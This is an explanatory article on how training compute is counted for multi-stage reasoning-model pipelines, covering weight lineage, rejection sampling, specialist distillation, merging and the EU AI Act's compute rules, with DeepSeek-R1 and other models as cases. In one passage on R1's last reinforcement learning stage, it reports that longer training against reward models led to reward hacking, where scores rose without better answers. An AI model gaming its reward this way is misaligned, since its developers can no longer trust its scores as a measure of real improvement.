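# Counting the compute of multi-stage post-training and experimental reinforcement learning runs

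## What is being counted when a reasoning model is trained in stages?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models, and lawmakers use it to decide which models need oversight. For earlier language models, one long training run accounted for most of the total. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, is trained in a series of runs that use different methods, and its developers usually try each run many times before settling on a final version. Its compute total therefore depends on which stages and trials the person counting includes.

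### The stages

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each training stage starts from a set of parameters, adjusts them, and saves the result as a checkpoint. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this sequence of stages in unusual detail for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, and serves here as the standard case.

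Pretraining starts with random parameters and a large body of text, 5.5 trillion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The software predicts each next token, measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This produces a base model, which continues text well but doesn't follow instructions reliably. Mid-training repeats the same computation on a much smaller selection, 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers. A long-context extension, which uses another 100 billion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model, then prepares the model for long documents, and all training after that is called post-training.

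Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen example answers, which for a reasoning model include long worked solutions. The computation is again next-token prediction, but only the answer tokens count towards the error.

Rejection sampling is one way to obtain such examples. A model generates several answers to each prompt, a check picks out the good ones, and the developers discard the rest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports typically drawing between 10 and 30 answers per prompt and using a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to select the best. Sampling produces a dataset for the next round of SFT but does not change any parameters.

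Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes the steps. A frozen copy of the model computes each answer's probability, the model in training does the same, and the update raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's.

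Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs only questions whose answers a program can verify. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each step, the current model answered 32 questions 16 times each, producing 512 rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens. A rule compared the final answer with the known solution, or a compiler ran the code against test cases. The software then subtracted the average score of each group of 16 from each rollout's score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Training made answers that scored above their group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. The model learns nothing from a question it solves every time or never, because all 16 scores are the same. Generating rollouts and updating parameters are separate jobs, often run on separate processors. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*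 (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) calls the two sides the generator and the trainer.

Real pipelines rarely run through this list just once. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, a second SFT and a second round of reinforcement learning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the second SFT used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems. They came from rejection sampling on the first reinforcement learning checkpoint. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists eight post-training stages, including separate ones for coding, web search and other tool use. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) adds a stage in which a teacher model supplies a target for each token of text the student model has written.

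Whatever the order of the stages, each starts from a particular checkpoint, and the resulting chain is the model's weight lineage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retrained a small Olmo 2 model and reports each link. Mid-training started from the end of pretraining, SFT from the end of mid-training, and DPO from the final SFT model, and two rounds of reinforcement learning continued from there.

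### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor reserved for one hour, whether or not it is busy, so 8 processors reserved for 10 hours make 80 GPU-hours. Multiplying GPU-hours by an hourly rental price gives the cost in dollars. The Olmo 3 team had 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors for about 56 days, or 1.38 million GPU-hours, which cost $2.75 million at $2 an hour. Pretraining ran on only half of the processors for the first nine and a half days, but the price covers the whole cluster.

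Getting from GPU-hours to FLOP takes one more quantity, utilisation, the share of a processor's peak speed that a job achieves. Erben and colleagues give the relation as

FLOP = number of processors × peak speed × time × utilisation.

An H100 peaks near 10^15 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format, and language model training typically reaches 20 to 60 per cent of that peak. Pretraining of the larger Olmo 3 model reached 41 per cent. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP to cost by dividing by achieved speed to get GPU-hours, then multiplying by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

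Reinforcement learning uses processors much less efficiently than pretraining or SFT. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and SFT. For reinforcement learning, their article gives 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, a discrepancy large enough to change a cost estimate severalfold. Utilization is lower in reinforcement learning partly because generating text uses processors less efficiently than training does, and partly because processors sit idle while they wait. Morrison and colleagues found that the trainer's processors were idle about 75 per cent of the time in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning because rollouts arrived too slowly.

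If nobody has published hardware records, we can estimate the FLOP with two rules of thumb. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter. The forward pass, which makes the prediction, takes 2, and the backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes 4. Training compute is therefore roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, N includes only the active parameters.

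The rules leave out compute that grows with the length of the text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the forward compute as 2N plus, among other terms, one proportional to the context length. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues put the undercount at about 6 per cent. The undercount will be larger for rollouts of 30,000 tokens.

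For a model with 7 billion parameters, SFT on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 7×10^9 × 10^9, or 4.2×10^19 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation on an H100, that is 29 GPU-hours, or $58 at $2 an hour. Generating 1 billion tokens of rollouts takes a third as many FLOP, 1.4×10^19. But if generation reaches only 5 per cent utilisation, it takes 78 GPU-hours and costs $156. Updating the model on those rollouts takes additional compute.

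Counting only training tokens can miss much of the compute. If a developer samples 10 answers of equal length and keeps one, each kept token takes 20 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. With 30 answers, generation takes 60. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) splits a reinforcement learning run into rollout generation, policy updates and reward scoring. Under its formula, a reward model as large as the model in training doubles the compute for every rollout token.

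### Final runs and development runs

A final run is a training run whose weights carry through to a released model. Development compute is the compute developers use for trials outside those runs. DeepSeek's much-quoted figure of $5.576 million for its V3 model covers only final runs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments.

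Most trials are small. An ablation changes or removes one ingredient to measure its contribution, usually in a model far below full size. The largest experiments that guided the choice of tests for Olmo 3's base model each trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. That takes about 6×10^20 FLOP by the rule above, and pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took some 1,800 times as much. Some ablations are run too late to influence the model. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 11 per cent of the speech model Moshi's compute, calculated from its records, to ablations and safety analyses done partly for the published paper.

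A parameter search runs the same stage several times under different settings and keeps the best result. For SFT, the Olmo 3 team tried four learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model), each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 GPU-hours. The runs that are not kept count as development compute. But the released 32-billion-parameter models derive from a merge of two SFT runs with different learning rates, so Morrison and colleagues count both runs as final.

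Interruptions are harder to classify. When a run crashes, engineers restart it from the last checkpoint and repeat whatever came after. The run stays on the weight lineage, and the repeated work is included in GPU-hours but not in 6ND, which counts each token once. In a rollback, engineers return to an earlier checkpoint because training has gone wrong, perhaps because the error has started to rise, and continue with different data or settings. The abandoned training did not contribute to the released parameters, so it belongs with development, even if the records show a single continuous job.

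That leaves whole runs that never led to a released model. Some full-scale runs end early or produce an unusable model, and each of these can use a lot of compute. Failed runs don't always use much, though. Only four of Moshi's 1,472 failed runs used more than a year of one processor's time. Other models finish training and may work well, but are never released. Denain and Wu include these models in research and development spending, along with experiments and synthetic data generation.

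Two ratios express how much all this adds. Write D for development compute and F for final-run compute. The development share is s = D/(D + F), and the development multiplier is m = (D + F)/F. Since 1 − s equals F/(D + F), which is 1/m, it follows that

m = 1/(1 − s).

A share of 50 per cent means a multiplier of 2, 80 per cent means 5, and 95 per cent means 20. Small errors matter a great deal when the share is high. Going from 95 to 96 per cent raises the multiplier from 20 to 25, while going from 50 to 51 per cent raises it only from 2 to 2.04. Morrison and colleagues measured a share of 82.2 per cent for Olmo 3, which gives a multiplier of 5.6 by the formula, and they describe the total as roughly 5 times the final runs.

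Both ratios also depend on the unit. Suppose development takes 80 per cent of the GPU-hours but runs at 20 per cent utilisation, against 40 per cent for the final runs. Its share of the FLOP is then two thirds, and the multiplier falls from 5 to 3. Denain and Wu make this caveat about their own spending figures. Morrison and colleagues cite the same difference in utilisation but conclude that the gap would widen in FLOP, when it would narrow.

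### What a total is for

Someone predicting what a model can do needs to measure compute in FLOP, and has reason to count only the operations that shaped the model's parameters. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out discarded branches because, in their view, such experiments advance the field more than any one model. Even then the prediction is rough, because a FLOP does not improve ability equally at every stage. Erben and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1's post-training used about 20 per cent of its compute but improved its reasoning disproportionately.

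A legal threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act, requires a compute count that different companies would calculate in the same way and that a regulator could check. Developers should also be able to estimate the count before training starts, which is easier for a planned run than for experiments they haven't thought of yet.

Cost is measured in dollars and includes idle processors and failed runs. It also varies by developer. The first to find a recipe pays for the search as well as the final runs, but Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the price.

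Even GPU-hours only approximate environmental impact, since processors draw different amounts of power in different jobs. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the generator's processors drew about 600 watts each and the trainer's drew 130 to 220. López-Rauhut and colleagues put Moshi's whole development at 3 million GPU-hours and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and also counted the effects of manufacturing the hardware. An environmental footprint has to include failed runs because they use electricity too.

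## Which earlier stages does a released model depend on?

The weight lineage of a released model is a single path, but the work behind it usually branches. Developers start several runs from one checkpoint, train some models only to write examples for others, and return to an old checkpoint once they have better data. We can draw this pipeline as a graph, with a dot for each run and an arrow from each run to any later run that used something from it. Many of the arrows leading to the release start at runs outside the weight lineage, and whether a compute total should include those runs depends partly on what they supplied.

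### Weights, data, signals and knowledge

A run that starts from another run's checkpoint inherits its weights. Arrows of this kind make up the weight lineage.

An earlier run can also contribute data when the model it produced generates text that another model trains on, as in rejection sampling. The second model does not inherit the first model's parameters.

In other cases, the earlier model provides a training signal by evaluating the new model's outputs, rather than by generating text for it to imitate. A reward model scores whole answers. In distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher model, the teacher may supply the probability it assigns to each token of the student's answer.

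Finally, developers may use nothing from a run except what they learned, such as which learning rate works or that a method fails.

A run contributed only knowledge if the developers could have deleted all its files after reading its results and still carried out the later stages exactly as they did. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a model from the Korean company Motif Technologies, describes a borderline case. Before reinforcement learning, the developers sampled four to eight answers to each candidate prompt and removed prompts that the model never solved or solved too consistently. They didn't train on these answers, but the later runs needed the list of remaining prompts, so this is a dependence on data.

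A run can also depend on an earlier run indirectly. If run B starts from run A's weights, and run C uses examples generated by B's model, then C depends on A through that data.

A model's weights can be traced back to the random parameters with which pretraining starts, but there is no natural point at which to stop tracing its data. DeepSeek trained its V3 base model on web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, acknowledges in its supplement that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Counting every data dependence would therefore add part of OpenAI's compute to DeepSeek's total. A practical count needs a cutoff, for instance at text that the developer generated for the model in question. Erben and colleagues would by default include all computation that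 contributes directly to parameter updates in the deployed model, and allow specific exclusions.

### DeepSeek-R1, run by run

DeepSeek-R1 shows how far a pipeline's sequence of stages can differ from its weight lineage. The weights in all its runs descend from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token.

DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to this base model without SFT and called the result R1-Zero. The run took 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts (sampled answers) each, or about 5.3 million in total. The maximum answer length doubled to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

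R1-Zero then supplied material for the first fine-tuning set. DeepSeek collected thousands of prompts, sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it following their examples, and people checked the output. DeepSeek-V3, the finished chat model built on the same base, cleaned up the reasoning and the summaries. DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and ran SFT on this small set to produce a checkpoint called Dev1.

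The first reinforcement learning stage turned Dev1 into Dev2, with an extra reward for staying in one language. Rejection sampling from Dev2 then yielded about 600,000 reasoning examples. For some questions that rules couldn't check, DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with a reference solution. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, some reused from V3's fine-tuning data. The full set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total.

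DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base, rather than continuing from Dev2, and fine-tuned it on the new set for two to three passes to produce Dev3. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with a section on R1, instead describes the second SFT as continuing from the reinforcement learning checkpoint. If that were right, the first SFT and the first reinforcement learning stage would both belong to R1's weight lineage. But DeepSeek's own list of training settings, which is better evidence, gives V3-Base as the starting point for both SFT stages.

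The last reinforcement learning stage took 1,700 steps and turned Dev3 into R1. Rules scored the reasoning tasks throughout, and in the final 400 steps two reward models scored general answers for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek limited the reward models to these final steps because longer training against them led to reward hacking, where scores rise but the answers don't improve. The helpfulness model had the same architecture as R1 and was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, and DeepSeek dropped the pairs without a clear winner. R1 depends on all this work because it contributed to the training signal.

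| Run | Starts from | Produces | How it reached R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random parameters | V3-Base | Weights |
| Reinforcement learning without SFT | V3-Base | R1-Zero | Data, by way of Dev1 and Dev2 |
| First SFT | V3-Base | Dev1 | Data, by way of Dev2 |
| First reinforcement learning stage | Dev1 | Dev2 | Data: about 600,000 solutions |
| Second SFT | V3-Base | Dev3 | Weights |
| Last reinforcement learning stage | Dev3 | R1 | Weights |

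R1 contains no weights from R1-Zero, Dev1 or Dev2. The first fine-tuning set included solutions from R1-Zero, and the second included solutions from Dev2. Dev1 was used only as the starting point for Dev2.

DeepSeek's supplement gives the cost in three parts, at $2 per hour for an H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours ($202,000), creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 ($10,000), and R1 took 41,000 ($82,000). The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. These figures roughly match the running times, since 198 hours on 512 GPUs for R1-Zero make 101,376 GPU-hours and 80 hours for R1 make 40,960. DeepSeek also describes those 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would make about 49,000 GPU-hours.

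R1-Zero and data creation account for 72 per cent of the total, all of it outside R1's weight lineage. The other 41,000 GPU-hours include the first SFT and the first reinforcement learning stage, which are also outside the lineage, but DeepSeek doesn't break the figure down. By the 6ND rule, the second SFT took 1.9 to 2.9×10^21 FLOP, or 1,300 to 2,000 GPU-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. R1-Zero's training averaged 9.7 GPU-hours per step, and at that rate the last reinforcement learning stage would have taken about 16,600 GPU-hours. On these estimates, the weight lineage accounts for roughly an eighth of the 147,000 GPU-hours. The figure for GPU-hours per step is the least certain part, because it depends on how long the answers were.

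The $294,000 excludes trials on a model with 30 billion parameters, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 processors before scaling up. As far as the supplement describes these trials, the released model used only what DeepSeek learned from them. The figure also excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that pretraining took about 2.66 million H800 hours, based on 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 hours per trillion. The 147,000 GPU-hours of post-training add 5.5 per cent to that.

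### What a kept example costs

Rejection sampling can be cheap or expensive depending on how many samples the developers throw away. Let c be the average cost of generating and checking one sample, and a the acceptance rate, the fraction of samples that the developers keep. Then n samples cost nc and leave na examples, so

cost per kept example = nc / na = c / a.

Each kept example takes the compute of 2 samples at an acceptance rate of 50 per cent and of 20 samples at 5 per cent.

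Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters writes answers of 5,000 tokens. Each answer takes 3.7×10^14 FLOP, or 7.4 seconds on an H800 at 5 per cent utilisation. If the developers accept 50 per cent of answers, they must generate 1.2 million samples to keep 600,000, which takes 2,500 GPU-hours and costs about $4,900. If they accept 5 per cent, they must generate 12 million samples, which takes 24,700 GPU-hours and costs about $49,000. One pass of training on the kept answers takes only about 460 GPU-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, whatever the acceptance rate.

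DeepSeek has not published its acceptance rate, but the 5,000 GPU-hours for data creation limit how low it could have been. The reasoning examples in the final set contain about 4.1 billion tokens. Generating that many tokens once takes about 1,700 GPU-hours at 5 per cent utilisation, so the budget covered at most three samples for each one kept, or six at 10 per cent utilisation. This assumes rejected answers were no longer than accepted ones.

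The assumption matters because c must be averaged over all samples, including the rejected ones. A failed answer may run on until it reaches the length limit. If rejected answers are twice as long as accepted ones, at a 5 per cent acceptance rate each kept example takes 39 times as much compute as generating one accepted answer, instead of 20 times.

The acceptance rate also differs from the share of correct answers. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) kept at most one correct answer per prompt. If a developer following that rule draws 16 answers to a prompt and 8 are correct, the acceptance rate is 1 in 16.

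Using the average success rate across prompts can also underestimate the sampling required. Suppose a model solves one prompt half the time and another 5 per cent of the time. Sampling until each has a correct answer takes 2 and 20 attempts on average, or 11 per example. Calculating from the average success rate of 27.5 per cent gives only 3.6. A dataset that must include hard problems can therefore need far more compute than an estimate based on the model's overall accuracy.

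*Compress-Distill* (2026), a study of shortening worked solutions before training on them, reports measured compute. A teacher model answered 345,383 questions in about 348 H100-hours, or 3.6 H100-seconds per sample. Of these answers, 283,335 were correct, an acceptance rate of 82 per cent, which works out to 4.4 H100-seconds per correct answer. Shortening the correct answers took another 76 hours. Even with this high acceptance rate, the preparation took about 1.5 times as long as training all 55 student models, which needed 281 hours in total.

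### Specialists combined into one model

Many developers now train a separate specialist model for each kind of task and then combine the specialists' abilities in one model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes specialists for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search, as well as writing and general questions. Each started from the same V3.2 base checkpoint and went through large-scale reinforcement learning. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which went through thousands of further steps of reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent and general tasks together. DeepSeek found that training on the specialists' data brought a model to just below their level and that the later reinforcement learning closed the gap.

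The specialists' reinforcement learning affected V3.2 only through the data they generated. DeepSeek says its post-training budget exceeded 10 per cent of the pretraining cost, but doesn't say how much of that budget went into the specialists. If the pretraining cost is V3's 2.66 million GPU-hours, 10 per cent is 266,000, well above the 147,000 used for R1, R1-Zero and their data. The comparison is rough because V3.2's base model had also gone through continued pretraining, including a 944-billion-token stage for a new attention mechanism.

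For its next generation, DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, which uses specialists as teachers. The student writes an answer, and a teacher computes probabilities for the next token at each position. If p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's, training minimises the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, which is zero when the two models agree completely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than ten teachers, each of which had gone through its own SFT and reinforcement learning. Motif's developers used a simpler version that compares p and q only for the token the student wrote. DeepSeek judged that version too noisy and often unstable. Both versions require the teacher to process the whole answer.

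The weight lineage can then exclude reinforcement learning entirely. Motif's developers trained a general SFT model, branched seven specialists from it (six by reinforcement learning and one by further SFT), and distilled all seven back into the original SFT model. The weight lineage of Motif 3 therefore runs from pretraining to SFT to distillation, without any of the six reinforcement learning runs. It also excludes an earlier SFT model, which the developers used only to find weaknesses and build data before they restarted from the pretrained checkpoint. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) presents the same basic design as a general recipe in which specialists branch from the student and later teach it.

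Nvidia arranged the stages differently in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The student went through SFT, reinforcement learning and a distillation warm-up before repeated rounds of distillation from specialists, so some reinforcement learning is part of the weight lineage. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models released together. Super went through two stages of distillation from specialists after reinforcement learning, and Lightning skipped distillation. Knowing that a developer used specialists is therefore not enough to tell which runs passed on their weights.

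By the rules of thumb, generation and the update together take at least 8 FLOP per parameter for each token in reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation adds 2 for a teacher of equal size to score the token, bringing the total to 10. If twelve such teachers each scored every token, the total would be 32. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sending each prompt to only one of twelve specialists, so that the compute for scoring did not depend on the number of teachers.

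Training the teachers can take much more compute than scoring. Suppose seven specialists each go through reinforcement learning on as many tokens as the student later sees in distillation. Their training then takes 56 FLOP per parameter (7 × 8) for every 10 in the distillation stage, and a count of the weight lineage would include only 15 per cent of the compute used after SFT. Real runs differ in length, and Motif has not published FLOP totals for its own.

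Research papers often leave out the compute used in earlier stages when they compare methods. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports 16.4 GPU-hours for its distillation method, against 18.8 and 36.9 for two alternatives. The paper makes clear that these figures cover only student training and exclude the compute for the teacher's reinforcement learning and for generating the text used to prepare the teacher.

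A compute total can omit even the teacher's scoring. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows this for training on text that the teacher has written in advance. The teacher has to process the text again at each update unless the developers also saved its probabilities. If they did, a count of the training run alone leaves out the scoring, because the teacher did that computation earlier.

Developers can also use the same teachers to supply either data or training signals. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* trained some students to imitate correct answers from specialist teachers, and trained others by having the same teachers score answers that those students wrote to the same prompts. The teachers' reinforcement learning used the same amount of compute in both cases. A rule that included compute behind data but excluded compute behind training signals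 would give the two groups of students very different totals.

### Merged checkpoints

Developers can also combine models by averaging their weights, which requires models with the same architecture and usually a common ancestor. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) explains that its developers could either merge the weights of five specialists in visual and related tasks or distil them, because all five came from one base model.

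A merged model's weights are computed from those of every model in the merge, whereas a distilled model does not inherit its teachers' weights. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a model for corporate use. Its developers started three reinforcement learning runs from the same SFT checkpoint, one for each domain, and merged the results in two steps. All three runs belong to the weight lineage and count in full, because a run's share of the merge doesn't change how much compute it used. The developers also tried a short SFT stage after merging, which brought no net improvement, and a single reinforcement learning run on mixed tasks. Neither is part of the final pipeline, so both count as development compute. To choose the blending proportions, the developers tested many merged candidates, which took compute but no training.

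Merging can turn a seemingly wasted repeat into a final run. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) tested merging on two mid-training runs of a 2-billion-parameter model that differed only in the random order of the data. Merging checkpoints within each run gave average benchmark scores of 49.49 and 49.55, and merging across both gave up to 50.07, a small gain for a second mid-training run. Once developers merge the runs, both are on the weight lineage, but without the merge one of them would count as development compute. That run's classification therefore depends on a decision that developers may make only after it has finished.

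### Shared bases and double counting

Several releases often share one large pretraining run. DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1 all start from V3-Base, which took 2.66 million GPU-hours to pretrain. Each model depends on the whole run, so it is reasonable to include all of it in each model's total. But adding those totals together counts the shared compute more than once. R1-Zero's pretraining and reinforcement learning come to 2.76 million GPU-hours. R1's come to 2.81 million if we include R1-Zero and data creation. The sum is 5.57 million, but the two models together used only 2.81 million, because R1's total already includes all of R1-Zero's.

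The same mistake can happen within a single release. Pretraining Motif 3 on 12.5 trillion tokens with 13.2 billion active parameters took about 9.9×10^23 FLOP. Someone who calculated the full training compute of the student and each of its seven teachers, then added the eight totals, would count that run eight times and get 7.9×10^24 FLOP from pretraining alone. This is about 79% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the actual pretraining run used about 10%.

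To avoid this, list each run once with only its own compute, leaving out whatever came before it. Then decide which kinds of dependence to follow, trace them back from the release, and add up the runs on the list that you reach. A run counts once even if several arrows lead back to it. In symbols, if A is the set of runs reached from a release and c(r) is the compute of run r alone, the total is the sum of c(r) over A. For two releases with sets A and B,

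combined compute = compute of A + compute of B − compute of the runs in both.

Listing runs instead of models also removes an apparent circular dependency. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3's post-training included distillation from one of the R1 series models. R1 in turn used V3's fine-tuning data and judgements. If each model's total had to include the other's, neither could be calculated. But each run could use only what earlier runs had produced, so no two runs depend on each other.

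Listing the runs also reveals dependences that are not clear from model names. DeepSeek released six smaller models, with names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which it made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples it had also used for R1. Dev2 generated the reasoning examples in that set, rather than the finished R1. The smaller models therefore depend on the first reinforcement learning stage, while the last stage, which produced R1, contributed nothing to their training data.

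Another way to make the totals add up is to split shared compute between releases. If V3-Base had two releases, each would be assigned 1.33 million GPU-hours of pretraining, and a third release would reduce that to 0.89 million. This works for dividing a bill, but a model's total would fall whenever its developer released another model from the same base, even though the first model hadn't changed. For small models, the choice of whether to split can determine most of the total. An average student run in *Compress-Distill* took about 5 GPU-hours, so counting the full 424 hours of data preparation toward one student would add about 80 times its training compute, while an equal split would add 1.5 times.

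A published total is easiest to combine with others when its developer says where the count starts and what it omits. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists GPU-hours for what it calls the released lineage, which add up to about 53,200, including 17,205 for SFT and 763 for reinforcement learning. The report excludes discarded runs, retries, ablations and experimental branches. It also excludes the compute used to translate text, which the model depends on through its data. The list begins with a warm-up and continued pretraining, so it omits the original pretraining of the starting model. A total for the full weight lineage has to include that run, but if the starting model is in the same comparison, the run should be counted only once.

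## What do laws and published standards include and leave out?

Developers who have listed the runs behind a release must still decide which ones to count. The European Union has published unusually detailed rules for this because legal duties depend on the total. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market, must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

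The Act gives little guidance on how to count compute. Recital 111, part of its explanatory preamble, describes the total as the computation used for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add the detail in an annex. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has told providers that it will base its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), they allow the Commission to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

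### What the Commission counts

The annex defines training compute in two ways. For most general-purpose models, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For models with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it is the broader cumulative total. The narrower definition therefore applies to the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

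For the cumulative total, the European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. On this reading, pretraining, mid-training, SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning all count, although the term "reinforcement learning" does not appear in the paragraphs on what to include.

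The Commission has a separate rule for synthetic data, which is data generated by a model. If the public can't access the data, the provider should count the forward passes that produced it, including those for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the provider needed all of them to get the selected 10. In the earlier formula for rejection sampling, the generation compute for each kept example is therefore c/a instead of c. The Commission doesn't mention the compute for checking samples, which can be considerable when a second model checks them.

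The rule applies no matter who generated the data. Read literally, it means a provider that buys private examples from another company should also count the seller's forward passes, including those for rejected samples the buyer never saw. Few buyers will have the information to do this accurately.

If a provider merges or averages several models, or starts training from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts toward the total. The total for the larger Olmo 3 models would therefore include both of the SFT runs merged into them. If a developer took a model from elsewhere and trained it further, the total would also include the model's original pretraining.

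The annex also lists compute that providers need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be indistinguishable from other public data;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- work that improved the model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research into more efficient training, or failed experiments in generating data whose results the developers discarded;
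- training the parent models used in distillation, which earlier sections called teachers;
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions (networks that predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn);
- recomputing activations, the intermediate results of a forward pass, which training software sometimes deletes to save memory and calculates again when it needs them.

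Whatever the case for leaving experiments out, the exemption for human lessons covers most development compute, since most trials pass on nothing but knowledge.

The Commission writes that these items "need not be included", but providers may include them, so two companies with identical pipelines could report different totals and both follow the guidelines. The Commission adds that the list may change as technology evolves.

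### Applying the rule to reasoning models

Under the annex, the runs on DeepSeek-R1's weight lineage count: the pretraining of V3-Base, the second SFT and the last reinforcement learning stage. The rejection sampling from Dev2 also counts, including the discarded samples, because DeepSeek kept the dataset private. Training the reward models doesn't have to count. The annex is less clear about running those models to score rollouts, but the exemption covers only their training, so the general rule would include the scoring.

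The training of R1-Zero, Dev1 and Dev2, whose weights did not carry over into R1, is harder to classify. If fine-tuning on another model's answers counts as distillation, R1-Zero and Dev2 were parent models, and DeepSeek could leave out their training. The exemption applies even when the parent and student are the same model, so it could cover a model that learns from its own earlier versions. DeepSeek uses the word this way too, with "Distill" in the names of six smaller models that it fine-tuned on written answers. But some researchers reserve the term for matching a teacher's token probabilities, and the annex does not define it. Under that narrower definition, R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours would fall under the general rule, because its answers contributed to R1's capabilities.

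The same exemption matters for developers who train specialist models and then combine them. Motif's developers applied reinforcement learning to six specialists and distilled their abilities into a student that never went through reinforcement learning. The specialists were parent models under any reading of the term, so the Commission would not require the developers to count the compute used to train them. If the developers had applied the same reinforcement learning directly to the student, all of that compute would have counted. No exemption covers the compute that teachers use to score the student's answers.

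Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* criticises this kind of omission. It divides the compute for distillation into the student's training, the teacher's training and the teacher's generation of outputs, and argues that policies typically count only the first. It gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. The Commission's general rule is somewhat broader than these policies, because it can include the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. It still lets providers omit the teacher's training, which was by far the largest part in the DistilBERT case.

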